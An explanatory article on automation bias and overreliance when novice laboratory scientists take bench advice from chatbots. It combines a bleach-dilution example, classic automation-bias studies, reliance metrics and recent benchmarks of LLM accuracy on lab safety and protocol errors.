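# Overtrust and automation bias toward AI guidance among inexperienced laboratory scientists

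## What overtrust means at the laboratory bench

Overtrust is the belief that a source of advice is more reliable than it is. In laboratory work, the source may be a colleague, a printed protocol or a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in response to text or images. Newcomers to bench work ask chatbots which reagent to use, how strong to make a solution and how to make a sample safe to throw away. Some of the answers are wrong, and someone who has never done the task has little to judge them by. Psychologists studied a similar problem in the 1990s among pilots and student volunteers working with automated aids, and much of the subject's vocabulary dates from then.

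### A disinfectant ten times too weak

Suppose a student in her second week in a biology laboratory spills harmless bacterial culture on the bench and finds the disinfectant bottle empty. She knows that the laboratory uses diluted household bleach, so she asks a chatbot how to dilute bleach for disinfecting a lab bench. It returns a tidy numbered list that recommends one part bleach to 99 parts water, gloves and an open window. The gloves and the window are sensible, but the dilution is too weak by a factor of ten. Stanford EHS's *Warning*, a notice from the university's safety office, sets the working range for most biological material at 0.5% to 2% sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient), which usually means one part household bleach to nine parts water. The chatbot's dilution gives about 0.05%.

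The first problem was her question, which didn't say what she had spilled or how strong her bleach was. An experienced worker would probably have asked for a final concentration. *Bleach Inactivation of Liquid Biological Wastes* (University of Waterloo, 2022) says that anyone using a chemical for inactivation (treatment meant to make a biological sample unable to infect or grow) must know the final concentration, the contact time and when the solution was prepared. A trained reader would have questioned the figure 0.05% if the answer had contained it.

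Nothing in the answer looks odd to her, because one in a hundred does appear in real guidance. The Virginia Department of Health recommends it for small blood spills and keeps one in ten for harder cases, such as outbreaks of the gut infection *Clostridium difficile*. A poster from the CDC, the US public health agency, likewise lists a "strong" chlorine solution for floors and a "mild" one, ten times weaker, for washing hands. If she dimly remembers seeing 1:100 somewhere, the memory will reassure her. A more experienced reader might ask what that dilution is for. She could also have settled the question in half a minute with Virginia Tech's one-page *Bleach Dilution Table*, which lists 0.5% as 1:10 and includes nothing weaker than 1:50.

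She then pours 10 millilitres of bleach into a litre bottle and fills it with water. Anyone who makes the solution every week would expect to pour 100 and might well notice the difference. She sprays the bench and wipes it dry at once. The CDC's *Environmental Services* guidance explains that a disinfectant's effect depends on its concentration, its contact time and the amount of organic matter present. Spilled culture medium is organic matter. An experienced scientist would have let the solution stand, but it would still have been weaker than the rule requires.

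The bench now looks the same as it would after the correct treatment. This is a silent error, a mistake with no visible sign when it is made, and only testing the solution or swabbing the bench would reveal it. Such errors can happen without a chatbot or a beginner. *Disinfectant Dispensers in Healthcare Facilities Often Fail to Deliver Safe Concentrations*, published in Healthcare Facilities Today, describes a study of ten hospitals in which more than a quarter of the automatic mixing systems produced too weak a solution and 14% dispensed no disinfectant, often because someone had not properly connected or replaced a container of concentrate.

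### Attitude and behaviour

We can't tell from the story whether the student trusted the chatbot too much. She may have doubted its answer but followed it because she was late for a seminar. Trust and overtrust are attitudes, while reliance is what a person does. Overreliance means following wrong advice, whatever the person thinks of its source. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. If the chatbot had told her one in ten and she had instead used a labmate's half-remembered one in a hundred, she would have under-relied on the chatbot, and the bench would have been no cleaner. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

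People's stated trust in an AI system can differ from their use of its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research finding that people may accept advice from a system about which they have reservations. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and their readiness to rely on it, and also made decisions with its advice. Their scores had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. A survey in which students call chatbots unreliable is therefore rather weak evidence of whether they follow a chatbot's advice at the bench.

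Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead a person to do something wrong by following the aid's advice (a commission error) or to fail to act because the aid did not prompt it (an omission error). For example, many DNA and RNA extraction kits contain guanidine salts, and Stanford EHS warns that these react with bleach to form toxic gases, which can be fatal at high exposure. A student who adds bleach to the liquid waste from such a kit because a chatbot recommended it makes a commission error. If she instead asks only how much to dilute the bleach, and the chatbot answers correctly but doesn't mention the kit, so she never opens its safety data sheet, she makes an omission error. This error is arguably harder to guard against because the answer contains nothing false.

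Alberdi (2009) and co-authors objected to the word "overreliance" because it suggests a cause, that the person leaned too hard on the machine, when several different mechanisms may be at work. They argued that the word can lead to remedies, such as training, that miss some of those mechanisms. From here on, "overreliance" describes only behaviour, whatever its cause.

### Where the terms come from

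In a 1997 review of the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance, which they said leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the failure to use an aid that would have helped. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that might have served them well. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), noted that earlier research had found both misuse and disuse to be common among operators.

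Accidents can't be used to measure how often people make such errors, so Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid on the same simulated flight task. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted six times.

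Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives; one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still scored higher overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for the unaided group. The gain came from events that the aid got right, but the aid also introduced new kinds of error.

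Skitka's participants estimated that the aid had been about 81% reliable on average, both at noticing events and at giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94% for each. As a group they underestimated the aid, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between attitude and behaviour, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a simulated flight, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

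In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several safeguards. Adding a second crew member, attaching the word "Verify" to each directive, and instructing participants that they must verify each made no difference to commission or omission errors. Teaching participants about these errors lowered the average number of commission errors from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

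How much of this applies at the bench is debatable. The volunteers had to respond within seconds while attending to a joystick. A student with a spill has minutes and can usually put the bottle down, so she should be less prone to error. However, the volunteers had the correct reading on their own screen and knew it was infallible. The student's nearest equivalent is a table on another website or a data sheet in a drawer, and she has to suspect that she needs it before she will look. The flight figures can't be used to estimate error rates in laboratories, but they make it hard to believe that a warning such as "this tool can make mistakes" will be enough by itself, since the volunteers had received that kind of warning.

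### Counting appropriate reliance

Following AI advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so a fair measure has to separate good advice from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a method that about half of the later studies of appropriate reliance have used. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Researchers then calculate two ratios from these answers.

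- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect score is 1, or 100%, on both AI reliance and self-reliance. In the researchers' own experiment, participants recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation scored 29.59% on AI reliance and 71.87% on self-reliance, so they were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. Both scores are needed to judge a design change, because a single score could hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised AI reliance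 but lowered self-reliance.

The method works well for people who know something about the task, but it can go badly wrong for beginners. In a hypothetical example, ten experienced workers and ten beginners each use it to answer ten bench questions, which makes 100 cases per group. The chatbot is wrong in 20 of them.

| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Experienced workers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
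| Wrong | Right | 32 cases, 16 switch | 72 cases, 54 switch |
| Right | Wrong | 12 cases, 9 hold firm | 2 cases, 2 hold firm |
| Right | Right | 48 cases | 8 cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 cases | 18 cases |

The beginners score higher than the experienced workers on both ratios. On AI reliance they score 54/72, or 75%, compared with 16/32, or 50%. On self-reliance they score 2/2, or 100%, compared with 9/12, or 75%. But if nobody in the bottom row reaches the right answer, the beginners end up wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the chatbot is wrong, and the experienced workers in 11 of 20.

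The bottom row enters neither ratio. Schemmer and colleagues left it out deliberately because when person and machine agree from the start, no one can observe which of them the person relied on. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) build the same restriction into their definitions. The logic is sound. However, an older way of counting does label the bottom row overreliance, because it looks only at whether the person ended up with the wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) show this in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, with a table of all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues object that the older count cannot distinguish a person whom the AI misled from one who would have failed alone. That is a serious defect for research on persuasion,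 but it matters much less for bench safety, because the bleach is equally weak whether or not the AI caused the mistake.

A more basic misfit is that the student with the spill had no first answer, which was why she asked. An experiment can make her guess, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took a first answer before showing the advice, but sticking to a guess takes little skill. Even in the hotel-review study, people working alone were right only about 55% of the time on a two-way choice, so a fair number of those who "correctly" resisted the AI must have stuck with a lucky guess.

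A beginner who gets a doubtful answer should stop and then ask someone or look it up. Neither ratio accounts for this. A better measure would take all the wrong answers a beginner receives and count how many she acts on and how many she checks first. It would also count the right answers she discards. Some experiments measure part of this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and in 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. However, they had to decide on the spot and could not ask a colleague first.

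Novices differ in how much help they have nearby. A novice here is a person with little or no hands-on experience of the task, whatever else they know. A new student usually has a supervisor and the laboratory's own protocols. A computational researcher who moves to the bench after years of analysing other people's data may spot a misnamed gene at once but miss a wrong dilution, and colleagues may assume that someone so senior needs no help. A hobbyist in a garage or a community laboratory may have no safety office to call. Very few experiments on AI advice involve any of these groups. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, who were also novices but rarely faced consequences for a wrong answer.

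## Why a beginner fails to notice a wrong answer

To notice a wrong answer, a reader has to examine it and know something that conflicts with it. A beginner at the bench may do neither. The student who mixed her bleach ten times too weak knew nothing that conflicted with the answer of one part in a hundred. Experienced people usually have the knowledge but still miss errors because they don't always check. Most of the theory is about whether people check, and much of it comes from studies of pilots and plant operators who already knew what a correct reading was.

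### What experience supplies

Teaching laboratories often use agar plates containing the antibiotic ampicillin. Students spread harmless bacteria on them, and only the cells that have taken up a resistance gene survive. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the recipe for these plates and the answer contains a mistake. Whether a reader catches it depends on the mistake and the reader's experience.

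The recipe might give the final concentration as 100 milligrams per millilitre. An experienced worker would notice the wrong unit without calculating anything, because she knows that plates usually contain about 100 micrograms per millilitre, a thousand times less. Like the one-in-a-hundred bleach, the wrong figure also appears in real protocols, as a common concentration for the frozen stock solution.

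Or the recipe might add the ampicillin before the agar is autoclaved (sterilised with pressurised steam). All the quantities are now correct, but the heat destroys the drug. People who have made this mistake remember coming in the next morning to plates covered with bacteria that should have died. Written protocols mostly record what works, so a beginner can read many of them without learning how the procedure fails.

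A recipe can also be wrong by leaving something out. A careful worker spreads bacteria without the resistance gene on one antibiotic plate to confirm that the drug kills them. If the chatbot omits this test, every sentence in its answer may still be true. A reader will notice the gap only if she knows what the test is for.

People learn to notice wrong answers by doing the particular task, so seniority in another field doesn't give them that ability. Researchers can test how well experience protects people in practice by inserting known mistakes into AI advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice.

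### The missing half of the question

Some answers that are right in general are wrong for the person who asked. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how fast to run a centrifuge to collect bacteria at the bottom of a tube, and it recommends 3,000 revolutions per minute. The force on the sample at a given speed is proportional to the rotor's radius, so that speed produces about 800 times gravity in a rotor with a radius of 8 centimetres and about 1,600 times gravity in one with a radius of 16 centimetres.

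The student didn't mention the rotor because she didn't know it mattered. Rereading the answer, however carefully, won't help her, because the text contains no error but doesn't match the machine in front of her. Her bleach question had a similar gap.

A supervisor at the bench can see the centrifuge and the bottle, while a chatbot works from what the student has told it. It can ask for missing details, but if it doesn't, a beginner has little reason to think it should have. Paying more attention or trying harder would not expose such an error unless it led her to a person or document that mentioned the missing detail.

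### Attention and a usually reliable aid

The oldest explanation for why readers miss errors they could find is that their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, which psychologists had usually treated as separate problems. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If the automation has nearly always been right, the manual tasks will seem to need that attention more.

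*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines, describes experiments in which people detected almost all of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only job. They detected far fewer when they had to monitor a highly reliable system while doing other tasks. To check whether inexperience or an unrealistic number of failures explained this, researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and got the same results. In another flight simulation, handing the monitoring back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved the detection of later failures.

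On this account, a novice would miss the most wrong answers when she is busy, and she is busy more often than an expert doing the same work. Measuring a small volume may take all her concentration while a timer runs on something else. She would also become less watchful after a run of good answers, so a very reliable chatbot would leave her least prepared for its next mistake.

The account only partly fits a beginner, though, because the bleach student could study her answer for a quiet afternoon and still find nothing wrong with it. Inattention probably becomes a larger part of the problem as she learns, because she would then catch more errors if she looked.

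### Trust without a track record

Lee and See examine how trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust can rest on the system's past performance, an understanding of how it works, or its stated purpose. A new user has seen little of the system's performance but has often read what it is for. In one experiment they cite, operators given a written description of an automated system's purpose began with high trust based on that description alone.

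A student who opens a chatbot advertised as a research assistant is in much the same position. People adjust their trust in industrial equipment reasonably well; studies find that it falls after a fault and recovers gradually if the fault goes away. The student can't adjust her trust this way after a silent error, because she sees no fault. As far as she can tell, the weak bleach worked, and she may trust the next answer more because of it. Lee and See describe a similar loop in automation, in which people may check a trusted system less often, and their trust may then keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

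People who can't judge a source by its track record tend to judge it by surface features. In a survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See conclude that trust tends to increase when a display gives concrete details that are consistent and clearly organised. A chatbot's protocol, with its numbered steps and exact volumes, fits that description even when the volumes are wrong. The protocol also consists of commands, and Lee and See note that people may comply with commands in a way they might not with plain information.

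Psychologists make a related claim that people take the ease of reading a sentence as a sign that it is true. This rule works fairly well with human advisers, because a labmate who doesn't know how to make a buffer will often hesitate or get the vocabulary wrong. It is less reliable with LLMs because they can hallucinate, stating something false as fluently as something true. If the claim is right, we should expect a novice to be more suspicious of a clumsy but correct protocol than of a fluent but wrong one. The findings on websites and cockpits support this only indirectly, because they concern layout and pictures. An expert presumably finds the same fluent text just as easy to read, but she is better protected because she also knows what range to expect for the number.

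Lee and See report that people with little confidence in their own ability are more inclined to leave a task to automation. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A beginner knows the laboratory less well than her supervisor does, so a chatbot's errors would probably reduce her trust less.

The same review includes a counterexample. In a comparison of students and pilots, the students had more confidence in themselves, tended to distrust the automation, and gave it fewer tasks. The explanation offered was that pilots were more familiar with automation. Inexperience at a task therefore doesn't always lead to reliance, and familiarity with the tool has to be considered separately. Someone who has used chatbots throughout university and has just started bench work is new to the task but familiar with the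 tool, which should make her rely on it more than either factor would alone.

### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that missing an AI's error is often a choice rather than a lapse. People compare the effort of doing the task themselves, or of checking the AI, with what they would gain. If checking doesn't seem worth the effort, they accept the answer. They may not be aware of this comparison, but it changes with circumstances. For instance, people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

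The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, participants followed wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, those who saw an explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations also reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand or when participants were paid more for a correct answer. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

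This would explain some earlier failures. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate, so Vasconcelos and colleagues would not expect it to help. The same reasoning fits Skitka's flight experiment, in which adding "Verify" to each directive had no effect on errors. The label didn't make checking quicker or a correct response more valuable.

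Checking an answer is hard for a novice. She can read a published dilution table in half a minute if she knows it exists. Otherwise she has to search for one and judge whether it applies, or interrupt a busy colleague with a question that may sound foolish. The benefit of checking seems small to her because she doesn't know what weak bleach could lead to and nobody is likely to find out that she used it. This account therefore predicts that she will check less than an expert would, although she needs to check more. It also suggests that her behaviour is easier to change than it would be if it came from fixed habits of mind, since other people can make checking easier.

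Mazes, however, are unusually easy to check. Anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it runs into a wall. A chatbot might explain the weak dilution by saying that bleach destroys proteins, which is true but doesn't help her judge the number. A useful explanation would give the final concentration, 0.05%, but she would still need a trustworthy rule to compare it with. The maze studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, but they can't show how large either effect would be in a laboratory.

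### The feeling of understanding

A person who believes she understands a procedure has even less reason to check it. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can encourage this belief among scientists. One role they discuss is AI as an "Oracle" that summarizes the scientific literature. They are particularly concerned about the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do.

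They accept that scientists must rely on other people's knowledge, because no one can know everything, but this requires keeping track of who knows what and who deserves to be believed. The experiments they cite suggest that people trust AI more readily with tasks that seem objective or require deliberation, and when workloads are high or the task becomes harder. Calculating a dilution is an objective task, so a beginner might accept a chatbot's arithmetic more readily than its career advice.

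A student might read a clear explanation of why bleach kills bacteria, find that she can repeat it, and mistakenly conclude that she knows how to disinfect a bench. A textbook can give her the same false confidence, but she soon has a question it doesn't answer and has to ask someone. A chatbot will usually answer that question too, so she has less need to ask anyone.

Messeri and Crockett offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and much of it concerns whole research fields, where they fear that AI will narrow the range of questions scientists ask. The argument plausibly applies to one student diluting bleach, but there is less evidence for it than for the accounts based on attention and effort. They also argue that more sophisticated models will not cure illusions of understanding and that more humanlike ones may worsen them. That may be true of understanding, but with a better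 model the student would at least have got the correct dilution, one part in ten, and cleaned her bench properly.

### Forty statements

A chatbot that is usually right can still give any reader, beginner or expert, a flawed protocol. Suppose it writes a protocol with 40 statements that could be wrong, such as volumes, temperatures and times, and each has a 98% chance of being right. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 40 statements are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%.

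If a beginner catches 10% of the errors and an experienced reader catches 70%, the beginner misses an average of 0.72 errors per protocol and the experienced reader misses 0.24. Now suppose the chatbot improves until each statement has a 99.8% chance of being correct, and the experienced reader grows so used to correct answers that she catches only 20% of the errors.

| Reader | Reliability of each statement | Errors expected | Share caught | Errors missed |
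|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Experienced | 98% | 0.8 | 70% | 0.24 |
| Beginner | 99.8% | 0.08 | 10% | 0.072 |
| Experienced, less watchful | 99.8% | 0.08 | 20% | 0.064 |

The experienced reader now misses 80% of errors, up from 30%. But the source produces a tenth as many errors, so only about 6 per hundred protocols get past her, compared with 24 before. Even if she stopped reading altogether, only 8 would get through. By a simple count of errors, the improvement in the source outweighs anything she could lose by relaxing.

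The count treats all errors as equally harmful. If the 0.064 errors that now get through were on average 3.75 times as damaging as the earlier 0.24, the total damage would be unchanged. This could happen if the improvements mostly removed trivial mistakes or obvious ones that people would have caught anyway. The experienced reader has also lost most of her advantage over the beginner, so a laboratory that relies on her to catch the beginner's errors is less protected than it seems.

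The invented figures also leave out some complications. Errors in a real protocol often come in groups, because one mistaken assumption can spoil several steps. This grouping would change the 55% but not the average of 0.8. The 98% applies only if the question contained everything the chatbot needed to know.

### When it makes sense to defer

One could argue that the student acted rationally. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time and she would be right perhaps half the time, she will do better by following it than by trusting her own opinion. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that when an AI is more accurate than people, following it blindly is likely to work about as well as using its explanations to check it. Lee and See mention a proposal that imperfect monitoring can be optimal because it balances the effort of checking against the probability of a failure. Even Skitka's students,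 who followed most of their aid's wrong directives, scored higher overall than students without an aid.

This is a sound argument against overriding the chatbot, as the beginner's figures show. At 98% reliability, 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong. She catches 10% of the errors, so she doubts 2 of them. Suppose she also doubts 5% of the 980 correct statements, which is 49. If she replaced all 51 doubted statements with her own guesses, she could correct at most 2 errors and might introduce 49 new ones.

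Looking up the 51 statements would do no such damage. It would take about 25 minutes, at half a minute each, and would correct the 2 errors. The student also has access to the supplier's instructions and the laboratory's safety rules, which are better sources on the strength of bleach than either she or the chatbot. The argument for deference leaves these out and compares only the chatbot with the student. The chatbot's average accuracy is also the wrong figure for deciding whether to trust it on a particular step. It may explain the chemistry of disinfectants very well but be unreliable on dilutions, and a beginner has little basis for telling where it is reliable.

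Her doubts would still direct her to only 2 of the 20 errors. She would do better to choose what to check by how much time an error would waste. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when the probability of an error multiplied by the time it would waste exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose a badly disinfected bench would ruin a week's work, or 2,400 minutes. The expected loss is 48 minutes at 98% reliability and 4.8 minutes at 99.8%, so spending half a minute with a dilution table is worthwhile in both cases. If an error elsewhere in the protocol would waste only five minutes, the expected loss at 98% reliability is six seconds, which is less than a half-minute check would take, so she may as well trust the chatbot.

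She can therefore reasonably defer to the AI on most of the 40 statements, but she should check the few that are easy to verify and would cause serious problems if wrong. To pick out those few, she needs to know what each step is for and what happens when it fails. Until she learns that, someone more experienced has to pick them for her.

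## How often AI bench advice is wrong, and which errors stay hidden

How much a beginner needs to check depends partly on how often chatbots are wrong about bench work, and nobody has a single figure for that. Researchers usually study it with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers that a model answers without a human user. The newest models beat people on some benchmarks and lose more than half the marks on others. The kind of mistake also matters, because some mistakes ruin an experiment by the next morning and others leave no visible sign.

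### Safety questions and safety scenarios

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2026) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 written scenarios set in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. Experts took key facts from textbooks and bodies such as the World Health Organization and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these facts to draft questions and wrote tempting wrong options. At least two experts then checked each text question against its source.

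GPT-4o also had the best score on the text-only questions, 86.55%, where guessing would give 25%. It may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions, but DeepSeek-R1, which did not, scored nearly as high at 84.49%. One question asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their effects only add up. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents, which GPT-4o did not choose even though its reasoning mentioned that this pair might increase liver damage.

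The scenarios describe work in progress, and the researchers used them for two tests. In one, the model predicts what would follow from a particular unsafe act, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85%. In the other, the model has to list the hazards itself, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 67.85%. The second skill matters more to a beginner, because she can't ask about the consequences of an act until she suspects it is unsafe.

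In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o warned repeatedly of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Across the models, scores on the hazard test averaged 70.31% for the most common hazards and 52.91% for improper operation, meaning mistakes in how people carry out the work. Improper operation had the lowest score of the four categories and is probably where a novice most needs help.

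A model could raise its hazard score by listing more hazards, since each one was another chance to match the experts' answers. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards at three, five or ten, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook GPT-4o-mini. A long list may also be less useful to a newcomer, who has to work out which hazards apply to her.

Giving a model correct reference documents does not guarantee a better answer. Zhou and colleagues tested a standard form of retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. It lowered the scores of most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and no model improved on every task. The researchers suspect that accurate but general safety text distracted the models from the details of the question. They also ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini inside ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that combines retrieval with calculation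 and other tools. Scores fell slightly on the text-only questions and rose slightly on the scenarios, perhaps because their longer descriptions made relevant passages easier to find.

Even the newest of these models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the chatbots students use today. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, including some that were somewhat newer. The researchers used a robot's cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then had to identify what was unsafe, explain the hazard and plan a safe course of action in their own words.

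The models' scores fell by an average of 32.0% from multiple choice to the freer answers. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 76.4% on multiple choice and 53.7% on the freer answers. The two scores measure different things, so some of the fall could come from stricter marking, but trained human annotators' scores fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but 41.7% and 51.2% respectively on the freer answers. In tasks of moderate or high risk, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the annotators.

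LABSHIELD concerns robots, and some of the models' difficulties came from overlooking transparent glassware. A student can see the beaker in front of her but may not think to mention it, and a chatbot would then have no more information about it than a robot that had overlooked it.

### Finding the mistake in a protocol

Other benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a procedure will work. ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 collection called LAB-Bench, asks multiple-choice questions about protocols to which experts have added an error. GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and people 79%. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now gets 83% on the 108 public questions. It scores higher than people because it answers more of the questions. It answered 98% and got 85% of those right, while people answered 91% and got 87% of those right.

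Scores drop when the model has to find the error without answer options. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a successor, ProtocolQA2, with 125 such questions and longer protocols. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that, with tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.0% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.0%. In every model family tested, the versions with tools did better than those without. This result is more encouraging than the one from LabSafety Bench, though it comes from a different task and newer models.

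Older results on free-answer tests were much lower. In BioLP-bench, a model must spot the one change that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 12.5% to 25.0% for four openly available models. In BioProBench, GPT-5 answered 70.58% of questions about protocols correctly but put shuffled steps in exactly the right order only 48.86% of the time, according to *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025).

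A low score can also mean that the questions are hard for anyone. To build OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, including some practical knowledge that is rarely published, and based questions on realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD scientists then took the test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. No model in that comparison reached it.

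Li and colleagues also made a test of their own from 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error. The model received no options and no description of a failed experiment. It had to name the type of error and rewrite the protocol correctly. Two other models marked the repairs, giving full marks for a complete fix and half marks for a partial one, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average repair score among the models that worked without extra software:

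| Planted error | Example | Right type named | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Steps that contradict each other | Samples and reagents prepared in different numbers | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Missing step | No step to stop a labelling reaction before washing the cells | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" | 47.4% | 25.3 |

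Claude Opus 5 usually recognised that a step was missing but often failed to restore it properly. The low score for vague instructions is harder to interpret, because if a protocol no longer gives the volume of buffer, it may be impossible to recover, and the best response would be to ask for it. The researchers warn against comparing any of these scores directly with those from ProtocolQA.

Planted errors might be harder or easier to find than natural ones, so the study also used 259 flawed protocols from teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 39.5 for repairing the students' mistakes and 35.9 for repairing the planted ones. For that model, at least, the planted errors were about as hard to repair as the errors newcomers make themselves.

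### Asking a chatbot to check

A cautious student might ask a second chatbot to check a protocol for errors. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested models on roughly this task, using 2,649 protocols, some sound and some with planted errors. GPT-6-luna flagged 56.64% of the wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 55.56%.

GPT-6-luna also wrongly flagged 42.76% of the sound protocols, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 50.00%. A student would have learned little from either model's warnings, and she might stop asking after investigating a few false alarms. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged only 9.52% of the sound protocols, but it missed about half of the flawed ones.

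Shao and colleagues trained a much smaller model for the task. It caught 70.27% of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged 9.37% of the sound protocols. But it had learned from errors made in the same way as the test errors, so it might do worse on mistakes that chatbots make naturally. None of these checkers was reliable enough to replace checking the supplier's instructions.

### Closer to daily work

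Scientists rarely follow a published protocol exactly. They change it to suit their cells, their equipment or the materials they have on hand. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) turned such changes, collected from the laboratory software platform Benchling, into 149 tasks. The researchers work for the company that makes Benchling. In each task, a model receives the protocol and a scientist's question, can search the internet, and answers once. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

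The models were relatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but did worse when the answer depended on a practised sense of which cause was most likely or which approach was best. Beginners lack that sense too, so they would have trouble noticing when a model's answer was poor.

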